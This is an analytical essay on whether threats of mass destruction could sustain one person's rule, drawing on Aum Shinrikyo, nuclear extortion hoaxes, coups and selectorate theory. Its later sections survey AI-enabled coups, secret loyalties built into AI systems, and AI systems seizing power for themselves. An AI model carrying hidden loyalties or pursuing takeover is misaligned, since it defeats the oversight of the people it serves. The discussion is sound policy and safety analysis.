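In March 1995, five members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway near the central government district. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* reports that twelve people died and about 6,000 sought medical attention. Tokyo Weekender puts the death toll at 14 and notes that purer sarin would have killed many more. Iklé cites experts who thought the cult had the technical ability to kill tens of thousands.

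The cult's other weapons did even less harm. Its attempts to spread botulism in Tokyo in 1993 all failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concludes that the cult never made a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties, despite its money and motivation. In *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, Ackerman (2019) reports that it also sought nuclear expertise from Russian scientists and probably tried to mine uranium in Australia. AI might now supply some of the expertise the cult lacked, but the cult had to manufacture and release its weapons as well as design them.

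Iklé sharply contrasted Asahara's skill as an organiser with his incompetence as a strategist. Asahara built a criminal organisation that had informants and defectors murdered with impunity, but he had only a vague fantasy of a new realm that would follow the fall of the Japanese government. According to the text on ephesians511blog, the cult was planning to attack the country's leaders directly and apparently had the means. But killing the cabinet would not have made civil servants or police officers take orders from Asahara.

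The cult did not try to coerce the government with its weapons. It denied responsibility for its attacks, and two days before the subway attack, members firebombed its own Tokyo headquarters to win public sympathy. The police arrested Asahara that May. Aum is good evidence that money and scientists do not guarantee a reliable weapon, but we cannot learn from it how a government would respond to an open demand from someone whose weapon worked.

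### Nuclear extortion in the United States

Many other people have made open demands, nearly always without a weapon. In 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windshield about a nuclear bomb supposedly hidden in the city. The writer demanded money and safe passage out of the country. A second note included a return address and a drawing of the bomb that an expert considered roughly accurate. The address was an abandoned house where a 14-year-old boy sometimes mowed the lawn, and his handwriting matched. The physicist Cameron Reed, who tells the story, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for dealing with such a threat.

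Four years later, someone demanded $200,000 not to blow up Boston. The search was a debacle, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Scientists and their equipment arrived at different airports, and the team had no power drills to fit radiation detectors into its rented vans. Nobody found a bomb, and the government created a permanent Nuclear Emergency Search Team. In 1975 a letter demanded $30 million to spare New York. It included a drawing by someone who clearly knew some nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom, but nobody collected it. The same year, an extortionist told the president of the Union Oil Company that a 20-kiloton bomb was on its property around Los Angeles. Searchers found nothing, and the extortionist went to prison.

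One extortionist did have nuclear material. In 1979 an employee of a General Electric plant in North Carolina stole about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and demanded $100,000. The employee threatened to send samples to newspapers and anti-nuclear groups, which would have embarrassed the company but not caused mass destruction. A specialist in the psychology of language studied the extortion letter and correctly inferred that its writer worked at the plant and had no technical training. Police soon arrested the thief, who led them to the uranium in a nearby field.

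Published counts cover different periods, but all include many hoaxes. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reports that by 1986 the FBI had investigated more than 70 nuclear threats and the search team had responded to 20, all but one of which were hoaxes. Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009) counts more than 100 threats and incidents over those years, only a dozen of which required the team to deploy. Reed puts the number since 1970 at about 350, including threats to attack reactors or spread radioactive material, and describes virtually all as hoaxes.

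Since 1978 a special programme has assessed these threats, using two teams that check each other's conclusions. The teams consider whether the writer seems determined enough to act, whether the device is technically feasible and whether the plan is practical. They therefore assess both parts of *p*, whether the weapon works and whether its owner would use it.

American authorities searched for bombs, studied the letters and tried to catch the people who wrote them, rather than paying. A city known to pay would soon have received many more letters. By a simple calculation that ignores this effect, Boston should have paid the $200,000. If a bomb would have killed 100,000 people and a government is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, paying is worthwhile when the chance that the bomb is real is more than one in five million, and nobody could have been certain enough to put the chance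 below that.

The hoaxes also gave officials good reason to doubt the next threat. If each threat had a 1 percent chance of involving a real nuclear bomb, the chance that all 350 would be hoaxes would be only about 3 percent. A person with superhuman powers would at first look to officials like another hoaxer.

Authorities faced a real bomb, though not a nuclear one, at a casino near Lake Tahoe in August 1980. Men pretending to deliver a copying machine had left a metal box there containing nearly half a tonne of dynamite. In a note, the extortionists demanded $3 million and warned that nobody, including the bomb's maker, could disarm it, but they promised to reveal the switch settings that would let people move it safely. Experts studied the box for more than 30 hours, evacuated the area and tried to cut the detonators away from the dynamite. The bomb exploded and demolished much of the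 building, but nobody was hurt.

The extortionist made a believable threat and offered a clear way to avoid the damage, but he never got his money. Evacuation had limited the possible loss to a building. It would help much less against someone who could strike any city, because that person could wait out the evacuation or choose another city.

All these people wanted money, and the boy in Orlando also wanted to leave the country. None asked to govern anyone, so even a successful threat would have produced only a single concession.

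### How a group might control a nuclear weapon

Ackerman found only 18 recorded plots by violent groups or individuals to get nuclear weapons, and doubts that all of them were serious. Most such groups can pursue their aims with much less destructive weapons. To prepare for the exceptions, he considers who would decide whether to set off a bomb. The leaders might decide themselves, let the people guarding the bomb decide, or give the guards a script to follow whatever happened. In a study of eight complex terrorist attacks with other weapons, the leaders kept control in four, delegated it in three and relied on a script in one.

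The choice affects whether a government can safely attack the leaders. Ackerman imagines that a faction of the Pakistani Taliban has stolen three nuclear weapons and that American intelligence has located its commanders. Killing them might end the danger, but they may have told their followers to detonate the bombs if they are killed, in which case the strike would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The president does not know what orders the followers have.

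Leaving the decision to the guards therefore helps to protect the leader, but makes it harder to promise restraint. A guard might panic or reject the leader's bargain. In the earlier calculation, delegation can raise *q*, the chance of destruction after compliance, as well as *p*. A script that didn't allow for a late or partial surrender could cause the same problem. If the leader keeps control, the promise is easier to believe, but the police can stop the attack by cutting the leader's communications.

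Ackerman expects a group with several well-hidden bombs and safe leaders to leave decisions to its leaders, while a group with one bomb and vulnerable leaders would be more likely to delegate decisions or script them in advance. He notes that a person acting alone needs no command system.

He calls hiding a bomb in a city and bargaining over it "nuclear hostage-taking", and thinks it would appeal most to groups that hope to run their own territory, such as separatist insurgents. To succeed, the group would have to communicate reliably, prove that it had the bomb, demand nothing worse for the target than the risk of an explosion, and be willing to compromise. The limit on demands is roughly the condition that Ellsberg's critical risk expresses. Someone who demanded control of the whole government would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. Insurgents can settle for part of a province,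 or for self-rule short of independence, but it is hard to see what part of a dictatorship a government could safely offer.

### Nuclear weapons in struggles within states

Taking over a state's nuclear weapons might be easier than building one. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of political crises in nuclear-armed countries, including France, China and the Soviet Union. Rivals tried to gain or keep control of the weapons, but nobody is known to have threatened to bomb the country's own people.

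On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed independence for Algeria seized its capital, Algiers. Scientists were preparing to test a nuclear device at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara. Maurice Challe, one of the rebels, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and asked him not to explode the device. The physicist Yves Rocard recalled Challe's words as "keep it for us, it will always be useful." President Charles de Gaulle wanted the test brought forward. Thiry hesitated, and the device exploded at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the rebel leaders had given up.

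The evidence for the telephone call and the early test is good. Several participants described them, and documents from the French atomic energy commission support much of their account, although the sources disagree about exactly when Thiry received and gave his orders. Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed the episode, thinks the rebels never had much chance of taking the device. They had not planned to capture it, and they could not have used it quickly because the machinery to assemble it was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores. De Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge. Some people at the base still feared that the rebels would use the device for blackmail, and Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who reviewed the case, stress that what happened to it depended on Thiry's choice.

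The story about China is much less certain. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong encouraged young radicals called Red Guards to attack officials across the country. Wang Enmao, the army commander in the Xinjiang region, reportedly threatened to seize the Lop Nor nuclear test base unless Mao restrained them. One chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais dates this to February 1967, while another mentions only an "indirect" threat by the region's party leader around December 1966. Neither gives the words of the threat or Mao's reply. If the report is true, Wang was trying to protect himself and his region from interference rather than to rule China.

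The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better documented. The plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. On 18 August they cut off communications at the holiday house where President Mikhail Gorbachev was staying, and the next day officers took his portable nuclear command console to Moscow. He was without it for about 73 hours, and Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) also reports that he lost control of it for three days.

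It is less clear how the plotters used their control of the weapons. Nikolai Sokov, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy, reports that they put nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours, probably to warn Western governments not to interfere. A former navigator told him that crews at a base near Khabarovsk had loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft, but that detail rests on one person's memory. Sokov could not establish whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of an incoming attack, but Pauly and Sagan think it plausible. According to another chapter, the chiefs of the three strategic services cut the plotters out of the command network.

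The consoles did not help the coup's leaders against the crowds in Moscow or soldiers who were unwilling to fire on them, and the coup collapsed within three days. When President Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, took Yeltsin's console and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." Yeltsin dismissed him the following year.

Sokov also describes an attempt by outsiders to seize nuclear weapons during violent unrest in Soviet Azerbaijan in January 1990. As bombers prepared to fly the weapons out of the republic, civilians blocked the runway and armed men reportedly drove towards the airfield. A bomber crew fired a cannon into the concrete until the crowd scattered, and the aircraft took off. This account is weaker evidence than the record of the Moscow coup because it comes from an anonymous participant and a second source confirmed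 only its outline.

The outcomes in Algeria and Moscow depended partly on whom officers chose to obey. In Moscow in 1991, people who held the means of launching nuclear weapons still could not make the city obey them.

### Leaders who can order a launch alone

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and so needs no plot to gain control of them. Arrangements differ elsewhere, and governments keep many of the details secret. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, most informed sources say that the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the general staff can each launch a strike, although some say that all three must agree. In China, senior party and military leaders probably decide together. When Sokolski and Tertrais wrote, Pakistan's prime minister chaired the body responsible for nuclear weapons, but few people doubted that the army would make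 the final decision.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the president's power to launch nuclear weapons already makes the United States a kind of monarchy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry reads the right to bear arms as a way of spreading military power through the population. Under that arrangement, a leader who wanted a war had to persuade legislators to vote for it and many people to fight it, and either group could refuse. Nuclear weapons take so few people to operate that a president can kill millions before the public has any chance to consent. Scarry recalls Richard Nixon's remark in 1974 that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes.

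Scarry's charge is about the power to start a war. That power does not make a president a dictator, because the president cannot use it to pass a tax or cancel an election, and voters and Congress can remove the president. Scarry is right, though, that no medieval king could have killed as many people as fast as a president can.

Several leaders of nuclear-armed states have been forced from power. Richard Nixon is the best example, because he had sole authority over US nuclear weapons throughout the Watergate scandal and still had to resign in August 1974. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, Mikhail Gorbachev lost office when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the Pakistani army overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 1999, the year after he ordered nuclear tests. None of them is known to have tried to stay in power by threatening a nuclear attack on his own people.

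A president who wanted to destroy an American city for resisting him would need other people to carry out the order. American officers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and this would be a very clear example. Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said that he had told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Such safeguards may fail. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair warned that no system can reliably prevent "misbehavior at the very apex of government."

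A leader's authority over nuclear weapons also comes with an office, and people obey the leader because they accept his or her right to hold it. In 1962, Charles de Gaulle asked French voters to approve direct presidential elections, partly because he thought a president needed that legitimacy to have sole authority over nuclear weapons. A leader who turned the weapons on citizens would risk losing that legitimacy, and therefore the obedience of the officers who would have to fire them.

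Leaders also have much better ways to deal with opponents at home than nuclear weapons, which would kill their supporters too. Police can arrest the organisers of a protest, for example. In January 1960, when settlers in Algiers rose against de Gaulle's policy, one of his ministers suggested using France's first nuclear device against them. He seems to have been half joking. The rising soon ended, and France tested the device in the Sahara that February.

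Someone with superhuman powers of their own would have no office to disgrace, but would also start without the police, courts and officials that Nixon and Gorbachev commanded.

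## Whether threats alone could sustain a government

If the ministers in the original example surrender before the week is up, premise 5, that the threatener gains continuing rule, depends on whether people keep carrying out the new ruler's orders. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising that a few people can govern many. He argued that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so every government depends on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards, who sometimes killed their rulers, "like men, by their opinion."

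Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government is useful to them, that the ruler has a right to rule and that property belongs to its owners. He thought fear could strengthen a ruler's authority but could not create it. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders. If everyone obeyed only from fear, they would have little to fear, because a single man's "bodily force can reach but a small way."

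That last claim is false of someone who can level a city, so Hume's argument does not rule out a government based on fear of one person. But levelling a city is very different from arresting a particular person, searching a house or collecting a debt, which is what guards do. Even for ordinary rulers, the power to kill did not bring the power to tax. Hume observed in another essay that the sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to attack individuals.

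### The people a ruler has to keep satisfied

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes whom a ruler has to satisfy in terms of two groups. The "selectorate" is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the "winning coalition" is the supporters the ruler currently needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power. If members of the coalition defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler loses power.

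In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 to spend. The money could buy a public benefit worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader has ten essential supporters, they would prefer to split the money and get $100 each. If there are a hundred, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public benefit.

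Supporters also stay loyal because a new leader might not keep them. A challenger can promise to do so, but nobody can enforce the promise. In the model, a supporter's chance of belonging to the challenger's lasting coalition is *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. If the challenger needs ten supporters from a pool of twenty, the chance is 50 percent. If the pool is 1,000, the chance is 1 percent, and a supporter who now receives $100 a year could expect an average of $1 a year after defecting, assuming the new coalition pays its members the same.

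A threat to destroy a city does not reward loyalty, because the explosion would kill a loyal police chief as well as one who plots against the ruler. The ruler could still buy loyalty with treasury money, but then the regime would depend on paying supporters, as ordinary dictatorships do.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method used to test the theory omits relevant variables and so biases the results. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two groups are for studying autocracies that lack working rules for choosing a leader. A ruler who took power by threatening a city would be an extreme case, since nobody would have chosen that ruler. But the ruler would still need people to run the tax office and the police, and would have to give them some reason to do it.

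### How dictators lose power

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. The figures leave out those who died naturally or left through an established process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. Of the 316 who remained, Svolik could establish what happened to 303:

| What ended the dictator's rule | Dictators | Share |
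|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 percent |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 percent |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 percent |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 percent |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 percent |

The insiders were members of the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces. Such insiders may be less dangerous to dictators now. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extended the data to 2012. It found that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 percent of those who lost office in the most recent decade studied. The share who fell during revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. These percentages include leaders who died or left lawfully, so they are not directly comparable with Svolik's.

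The power to destroy cities would probably protect a ruler best against foreign intervention, the rarest cause on Svolik's list. It would be less useful against a crowd outside the palace and of little use against the palace guard. In December 1989, a rally that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu had called in Bucharest turned against him. He ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, but as protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. He was soon under arrest, and a firing squad shot him after a brief military trial.

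A ruler whom nobody could hurt would avoid a problem that the political scientist Milan Svolik describes, in which soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to turn on the dictator. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped for this reason. An invulnerable ruler could arm soldiers freely. Svolik calls dictators whose allies can no longer threaten them "established autocrats", and cites Stalin and Fidel Castro. But both relied on armies, parties and secret police. Soldiers and officials could not overthrow an invulnerable ruler by force, but they could still ignore orders.

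### A tax that people quietly avoid

Suppose the new ruler decrees a tax of $1,000 a year on every household. The country has thirty cities, each with a million people in 400,000 households, and each city already pays $4 billion a year in other taxes. Nobody protests, but in every city 30 percent of households avoid the new tax by pleading hardship, claiming to have moved or never returning the form.

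Evasion deprives the ruler of $120 million a year in each city, and the ruler can either tolerate this or destroy a city as an example. Destroying one would cost the ruler $4 billion a year in existing taxes and the $280 million that its obedient households were paying. Even if the example frightened every evader in the other twenty-nine cities into paying, the ruler would gain only $3.48 billion a year. Most of the people killed would also be from households that had paid.

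The ruler would do better to ignore the evasion. But taxpayers can work this out too, and more of them may stop paying the following year.

The ruler might instead announce that any city where more than 40 percent of households evade the tax will be destroyed. If the number of evaders were equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 40,000 around that limit, one more evading household would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of pushing the city over it. People living alone who valued their own lives at $10 million would pay up to $250 to avoid that risk, so they would still gain by evading the $1,000 tax. Those who cared equally about everyone in the city would pay the tax, because a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 25 expected deaths.

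A threat of mass destruction would have more influence on people who cared about their neighbours, and they might report those who didn't pay their taxes. Medieval English kings used a system called frankpledge that grouped men in tens and fined the group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Ten villagers could watch one another, but few people know whether someone across a city has paid a tax.

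An ordinary tax office can enforce payment with much milder penalties than mass destruction. If it catches one in four people who evade a $1,000 tax, a total penalty of slightly more than $4,000 means that evasion costs more on average than paying, and people who paid have nothing to fear. A ruler who could destroy a single house could also single out evaders to some extent, but would still need someone to supply the right address.

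The ruler would also depend on tax officials to report how many people had paid. If 45 percent of a city's residents evaded the tax, the officials would have every reason to report 35 percent. Rulers with far more ways of checking have believed false reports. In 1959 the Communist Party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that the region would triple its meat deliveries in a year. It met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals. Production collapsed the next year, and the party chief killed himself.

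### Ruling through the existing government

The ruler might need to coerce only the twenty or so people who direct the existing police, courts and tax office, rather than frighten every taxpayer. These ministers would order fines for evasion, and taxpayers would pay for the same reasons as before. The ministers would also find it harder than taxpayers to believe that their own choices didn't matter, because a single minister's refusal might lead the ruler to destroy the city. Most officials below them could go on working out of habit, for their salaries or because they thought the ministers had a right to give orders. The ruler would therefore be relying on the government's existing support, including what Hume called opinion.

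Conquerors have often ruled this way. When Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, it left the Danish king, parliament and police in place, and the Danish government made many concessions to keep them. The arrangement lasted more than three years. But Germany had troops in the country throughout, and a lone ruler would have none. A similar arrangement could break down in at least three ways.

Ministers might only pretend to obey. Suppose the ruler issues 100 orders and thoroughly investigates five of them. If ministers have faked compliance with ten, the chance of discovery is about 42 percent, which is frightening when a city is at stake, but it falls to 5 percent if they have faked only one. They would probably fake compliance only with the orders they most wanted to defeat. The ruler could investigate more orders, but that would require loyal investigators.

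Ministers might also resign. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped functioning. Senior civil servants kept the ministries running, while the Germans relied more on their own forces. A lone ruler could probably fill the vacant posts by threatening to destroy the capital, but the new ministers might have much less authority over the police and civil service.

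The third danger is that some groups could gain from defiance. Suppose the ruler has threatened only the capital, and a governor in a distant province refuses to obey a decree. The governor could demand money from the ministers to comply, since they would suffer most if the ruler lost patience. Anyone able to provoke the ruler would have some power over the government. Opposition politicians could also win support by calling the ministers collaborators, especially in places the ruler had not threatened.

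Rivalry could help the ruler too. Politicians hoping to replace the ministers might report their deceptions, so the ruler would not need to recruit informers. But they might also invent accusations, and the ruler would have trouble telling these from the true ones.

Given these problems, the ruler would probably get the best results from a few large demands that are easy to check, such as an annual payment, a change in the law or a break with an ally. The government would then pay the ruler tribute, but other people would still decide most of what happened in the country. To control more, the ruler could order the government to create a police force loyal to the ruler, and threaten to destroy the city if anyone interfered with the force while it grew. If that worked, the result would be a dictatorship that depended on the loyalty of police officers as well as on the threat of destruction.

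### Replacing followers with machines

The ruler would need far less cooperation if AI systems and robots could do the work of police, soldiers and officials. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), governments cannot antagonise their security forces too much, or do too much harm to the people those forces come from, because the forces might overthrow the government or let others do it. The population can also revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken both limits by replacing soldiers and detecting unrest before it becomes dangerous.

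*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed some people to take part and many others not to resist, and advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed one leader and would never refuse an unlawful order. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, then wait for the army and government to adopt them. Or the leaders of the most advanced project could keep its best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers and plan a takeover. The proposed safeguards include systems that refuse to help with coups, tests for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop a few people from having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

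Some people argue that superintelligence would lead to dictatorship by default, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its owner wanted. In one illustration, the head of an AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, decides to seize power. The superintelligence defeats any troops the president sends to capture the data centres, and the agency refuses if Congress orders it to hand over control. On this view, democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

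The same argument includes two possible ways to avoid this outcome. If AI advanced slowly and many people controlled it, each new generation of AI might be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Alternatively, developers could build a superintelligence that protected democracy and refused orders to undermine it. But the superintelligence would have to resist attempts to change that aim, so nobody could correct it if its designers had made a mistake.

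Critics replied that officials at DARPA would probably hand the system to the elected government, and that the government would probably have taken control earlier. They pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not use it to take over the United States. These are good reasons to doubt that a particular official would attempt a coup, but not to conclude that the attempt would fail. Oppenheimer also could not have used the bomb without the army, whereas the imagined official would not need soldiers. A stronger objection is that there may be several superintelligent systems with different owners, none able to defeat all the others.

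The person might also lose control of the machines. A reader of the analysis of AI-enabled coups argued that anyone attempting one would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise it. A system with its own aims could then take power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) similarly argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A state cannot imprison AI agents or appeal to the feelings that motivate people, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty at all. According to the paper, automation will also leave these states with many redundant and discontented citizens. A ruler would not have to win over mechanical guards as Hume's sultan had to win over his human ones, but could not use pay or fear to regain control of them if their design was faulty.

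All these arguments are mainly about brute force, and none requires anyone to threaten a city. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which discusses AI systems that pursue their own goals, Bales distinguishes power over people, or getting them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one might have too little use for their work, and too little to fear from them, to try. Control over people is most worth seeking in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Even there, Bales adds, trading with people may be safer than using force against them.

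Much the same applies to a person who commands such a system. If the system could take money directly from bank accounts, the ruler could collect the household tax without the taxpayers' cooperation. The ruler would not need a tax at all if the system's robots could produce everything he or she wanted. While the ruler still needed some human work, machines could identify and punish the people who refused to do it, so the ruler would have no reason to threaten a million others. Weapons of mass destruction might still help keep foreign states away.

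A human ruler may want subjects for reasons that a machine would not, such as admiration or the enjoyment of being obeyed. Such a ruler might keep coercing people long after their work had stopped being useful.

### How a ruler who needed nobody might behave

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a ruler who needs no supporters has no political reason to spend any of the $1,000 on other people. How much everyone else receives then depends on the ruler's own preferences. Two writers debated this in 2026 while discussing what would happen if one person controlled an obedient superintelligence.

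The optimist in the debate argued that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers were cruel mainly because they were afraid, ignorant or competing for wealth. For example, Russian nobles exploited their serfs largely for money, and freeing them would have been expensive. A ruler with a superintelligence could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost, would not have to fear rebellion and could get honest advice. The optimist thought that decades of such security would improve most people's characters, and put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent. In the optimist's view, most of the remaining danger was that a sadist or psychopath would gain control.

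The pessimist replied that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them. King Leopold II treated the Congolese horribly while being good to the Belgians. People would not be safe just because the ruler had no use for them, since the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and still treated them terribly. A secure ruler could force a religion or ideology on everyone, or create new people who were more pleasing. The pessimist also doubted that the ruler would get honest advice, since rulers have always preferred advisers who agree with them and would want the same from an AI.

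The optimist answered that Leopold wanted rubber and the United States wanted land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence could get either without hurting anyone. Another participant doubted that comfort improves people, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything it asks for and never has to grow up. Someone else pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure dictator might try to control everyone's opinions.

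Leopold's record supports the pessimist more than the optimist allowed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that his winning coalition in the Congo was the Force Publique, the small armed force that ran his regime. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. He behaved much better where he depended on more people, and an obedient superintelligence would free a ruler from depending on anyone. The optimist is right that no past ruler has been completely secure. History therefore cannot settle the question, and there is little evidence for an estimate as high as 90 percent. Both writers would have preferred that nobody build a superintelligence that obeys one person.

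### What happens when the ruler dies

Even dictators who defeat every rival eventually die, as Stalin did after a stroke. In an overview of how totalitarian rule might become permanent, 80,000 Hours lists failed successions, war and resistance among the things that have brought such regimes down.

Ordinary dictators can sometimes pass on their power because much of it lies in organisations that outlive them. Hafez al-Asad of Syria prepared his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Asad then brought home another son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing possible rivals. According to Svolik, Asad also built a coalition of old comrades, business leaders and party officials to support Bashar, who became president in July 2000.

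If a ruler's power lay in their own body, no coalition could transfer it to an heir. Obedience might also weaken long before the ruler died. If the ruler had a 5 percent chance of dying each year, the chance of surviving twenty years would be about 36 percent. Unless the ruler was ageless, young officials would expect to spend much of their careers under another government, which might put the ruler's helpers on trial. They would therefore have reason to keep secret records, protect a few dissidents and avoid signing anything.

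A weapon that anyone could use would be easier to pass on, but an heir who received it early could use it against the ruler. If the heir had to wait until the ruler died, a guard or a general might reach it first. The ruler could leave it to a council, but as Svolik observes of dictatorships generally, no independent authority would exist to enforce the members' agreement.

AI might let a dictatorship outlast a normal human lifespan. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could help a dictator live much longer, or the dictator could give it control of the army, police and computer networks, with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software could keep those goals from changing.

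80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of lasting totalitarian rule over about the next century at below 1 percent, partly because it gives a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench their rule only a 5 percent chance of success. The economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Both figures are largely guesswork. A dictator who left a machine in charge would also have to get its instructions right the first time, because nobody would have the authority to change them later.
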